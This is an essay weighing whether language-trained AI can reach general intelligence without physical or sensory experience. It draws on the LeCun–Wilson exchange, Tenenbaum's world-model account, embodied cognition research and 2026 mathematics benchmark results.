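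Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a more demanding test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, cite this test as a sign that language alone is not enough. They object to a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly because its phrase "cognitive task" seems to exclude walking. They propose dropping the term AGI and aiming for systems that can learn to outdo people at any important task people do.

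If general intelligence is defined to include making coffee, it requires some physical knowledge, but text may already contain that knowledge. Recipes and manuals explain where the coffee and water go. An AI system must also find the filters in an unfamiliar cupboard, which requires cameras, and feel whether the jug is firmly in place. Only the skills of seeing and handling are good candidates for knowledge that no text provides.

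The two kinds of definition also explain much of a July 2026 exchange between LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. Wilson argued that AI systems already beat most people at most problems that people can solve on paper, while LeCun pointed to robots and cars. Both can be right, because Wilson's claim covers only written work.

LeCun often argues that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in a few hours, yet there are still no "level 5" cars, which would need no driver anywhere (heise online, *Meta's head of AI*). Waymo's level 4 cars keep to limited routes, and people watching through the cameras can step in in uncertain situations. The example is weak evidence against learning from text, because self-driving cars learn mainly from cameras and other sensors. If plenty of sensory data has not been enough for them, the example supports LeCun's criticism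 of training methods more than his criticism of text.

### The case that language goes far

Lupyan et al. argue that language makes difficult ideas compact enough to learn and reason with. Very few people could invent words for exact numbers, but almost anyone can learn them. People who have no number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them can count. A vocabulary contains thousands of such distinctions, refined over many generations. A powerful learner that has to predict text therefore acquires "a compressed model of the world", or at least of the world as people see it.

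Some evidence suggests that language helps people think. People whose language has been damaged by a stroke often do worse on reasoning puzzles that contain no words, and on noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Healthy people show some of the same difficulties when another task occupies their language. But in brain scans, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found that the brain's language network responds to sentences and not to arithmetic or to problems about what other people believe. They think language serves to communicate thoughts that arise elsewhere in the brain.

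Lupyan and colleagues reply that language could help build an ability that later works without it, which would explain why people who lose language as adults can still judge what others believe. This explanation is plausible, but it makes their view harder to refute, because the view then fits whether or not the ability is impaired when language is lost. Strokes can also injure areas that have nothing to do with language, so an impairment after a stroke may have another cause. The experiments on healthy people are better evidence, though they show only that language helps human thought, not that perception is unnecessary. Lupyan and colleagues themselves expect nonverbal data to be enough, and usually more effective, for the kinds of intelligence people share with animals.

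In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) argues that work on face recognition, game playing and driving produced networks with narrow skills, and that only systems trained extensively in language can combine facts about objects, numbers and people's motives in a single inference. He thinks language helps because it leaves out irrelevant detail. "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes 224 bits at eight bits a character, while he puts a 15-second, low-quality video of the theft at about 12 million bits, more than 50,000 times as much. A network that predicts words also has an easier problem, because there are far fewer plausible next words than possible next video frames.

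His explanation treats the smaller amount of data in text as an advantage, while LeCun's argument about bytes treats it as a weakness. But compression helps only if the writer kept what the reader needs. The sentence about the bicycle is enough for someone deciding whether to take the bus home. A lock designer would want to know how the thief opened the lock, which only the video shows. A writer can add that detail if somebody asks for it.

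In his own example, Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the other three. The model answered that the roll would move towards the short leg and might fall off. Rothschild calls the answer cogent but unsophisticated. It also overlooks that a roll standing on its end will not roll. And it is the expected answer to a puzzle about a sloping table, but a square table can rest level on its three equal legs until something presses down near the short one.

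Rothschild gives examples of what would prove him wrong. One is a system with no training in language that could continue videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims. Another is a game-playing system that learns new games as quickly as people do. V-JEPA 2's near-chance score on IntPhys 2 suggests that video prediction has not yet reached that level. Language systems may be ahead because developers have put more effort into them, although Rothschild notes that video games and video prediction have also attracted a lot of research.

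### The case that intelligence starts with a model of the world

The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that language extends an intelligence that is already there. Young children can model their surroundings and choose actions before they can speak. In his account, a thinker values an action *a* by the rewards it is likely to bring, minus its cost:

value(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *R*(*s*′) − *C*(*a*)

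Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ a possible next state, *R* its reward and *C* the cost of the action. LeCun's argument about planning depends on the same probabilities *P*, because choosing well between actions requires predicting what each would do.

Suppose someone wants to drag a table with a vase on it across a room, and a broken vase counts as a loss of 100. Dragging quickly has a 20% chance of breaking the vase, so its value is −20. Dragging slowly has a 2% chance, and the extra time counts as a loss of 5, so its value is −7 and it is the better choice. A planner that wrongly gave both methods a 2% risk would value quick dragging at −2 and choose it, even if the rest of its reasoning were correct.

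On this argument, a planner needs to know the consequences of its actions, but which consequences matter depends on the task. In a mathematical proof, the state is what the writer has already established, an action is the next line, and the rules of logic determine whether that line is allowed. A planner can be good at proofs and still misjudge what is likely to happen to a vase. LeCun is therefore right that a planner needs a world model in the strict sense, but for written work it may not need to be a model of the physical world. LeCun said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Proofs are a good check on whether a system is fooling us in this way, because fluent wording doesn't make an invalid proof valid.

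Tenenbaum's most relevant evidence comes from studies of stacked blocks. In a study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, language models that could process images had trouble judging whether a pictured tower would fall, though they could name the blocks' colours. An older program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick reconstructed such scenes in three dimensions and simulated the next few moments, much as a video game does, and its predictions closely matched people's judgements. The same method worked on a problem similar to LeCun's pushed table, in which people judged whether a bump to the table would knock more red or more yellow blocks onto the floor.

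Tenenbaum and three colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions, such as one of several tall red stacks near the centre of the table and a few short stacks at its edge. A language model translated each description into code, and a simulator ran it. The average results from several translations and simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as the program that worked from pictures.

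These results support Tenenbaum's recommendation to combine a language model with a simulator. They don't show that text lacks the physics, because programmers wrote the simulator's rules as code, which is a kind of text. The image models may also have misjudged where the blocks were. In a newer prototype, a language model is told that a canoeist barely slept, proposes how tiredness affects the race, and then writes a small program to work out the result. The prototype's answers were closer to people's than those of a language model alone, but the idea that tired people paddle badly came from the language model. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and acknowledges that in the domains with the best predictions, researchers wrote at least part of the world model themselves.

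### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. AI made this progress in mathematics without comparable progress in robotics. In 2026 tests by Berman and colleagues, no language model ever made a humanoid robot stand up.

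This is strong evidence for Wilson's claim about problems on paper. It counts less against LeCun's view, since he never expected mathematics to come last. He often cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus are easier for computers than the physical tasks people do without thinking. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that it is remarkable that people could invent chess and science in the first place. By that standard, scoring well on problems somebody else has set is only part of what a general intelligence should be able to do.

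Astra's score also does not show that text was enough, because Astra was not trained only on text. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1, a text-only model, had solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American school students. Some of R1's skill came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check, but none of it came from pictures. Mathematics at this level therefore does not require visual training. The AIME is far easier than Tier 4, so research-level mathematics could still require it.

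### Whether missing physical knowledge weakens abstract thought

Theories of embodied cognition hold that people think, even about abstract subjects, with the same systems they use to perceive and act. In their 2000 book *Where Mathematics Comes From*, George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people understand arithmetic through experiences such as collecting objects and walking along a path. If every thinker needs such experience, a system without it should have trouble with abstract problems as well as physical ones.

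*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, on the grounds that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But those examples also share other features, such as breathing, and until recently there were no disembodied candidates to compare them with, so the pattern alone cannot show which features matter. The paper also suggests that language models may have only "simulated" general intelligence. If simulated and real intelligence can do the same things, no test could distinguish them, and Goldfeder and colleagues set a similar distinction aside for this reason.

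Experiments on people have given the theory mixed support. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people were quicker to confirm that a sentence such as "Open the drawer" made sense if they answered by moving a hand towards the body, as they would to open a drawer. Many researchers took this as a sign that people use their systems for movement to understand sentences. When 18 laboratories repeated the experiment with a plan published in advance, they found no reliable effect. Even a reliable effect would have shown only how people understand sentences, not that this is the only way to understand them.

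Language models provide a more direct test, and so far the results mostly count against the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but only four points out of ten for visual processing. Defenders of embodied cognition could point instead to the uneven results that Tenenbaum describes. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A gap in basic understanding would explain why a model fails on problems that are easy for children. But contests for young children often use drawings, so the model may have misread the pictures. Testing it on the same problems in words would help show which explanation is right.

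To test whether physical experience improves abstract reasoning, researchers could take two copies of a text-only model, train one further on video and robot recordings, and train the other on more text with the same amount of additional computation. They would then compare the two on new written proofs. Existing comparisons don't answer this question, because Yang and colleagues tested sensory knowledge rather than proofs, and Han and colleagues studied how text affects reasoning about images.
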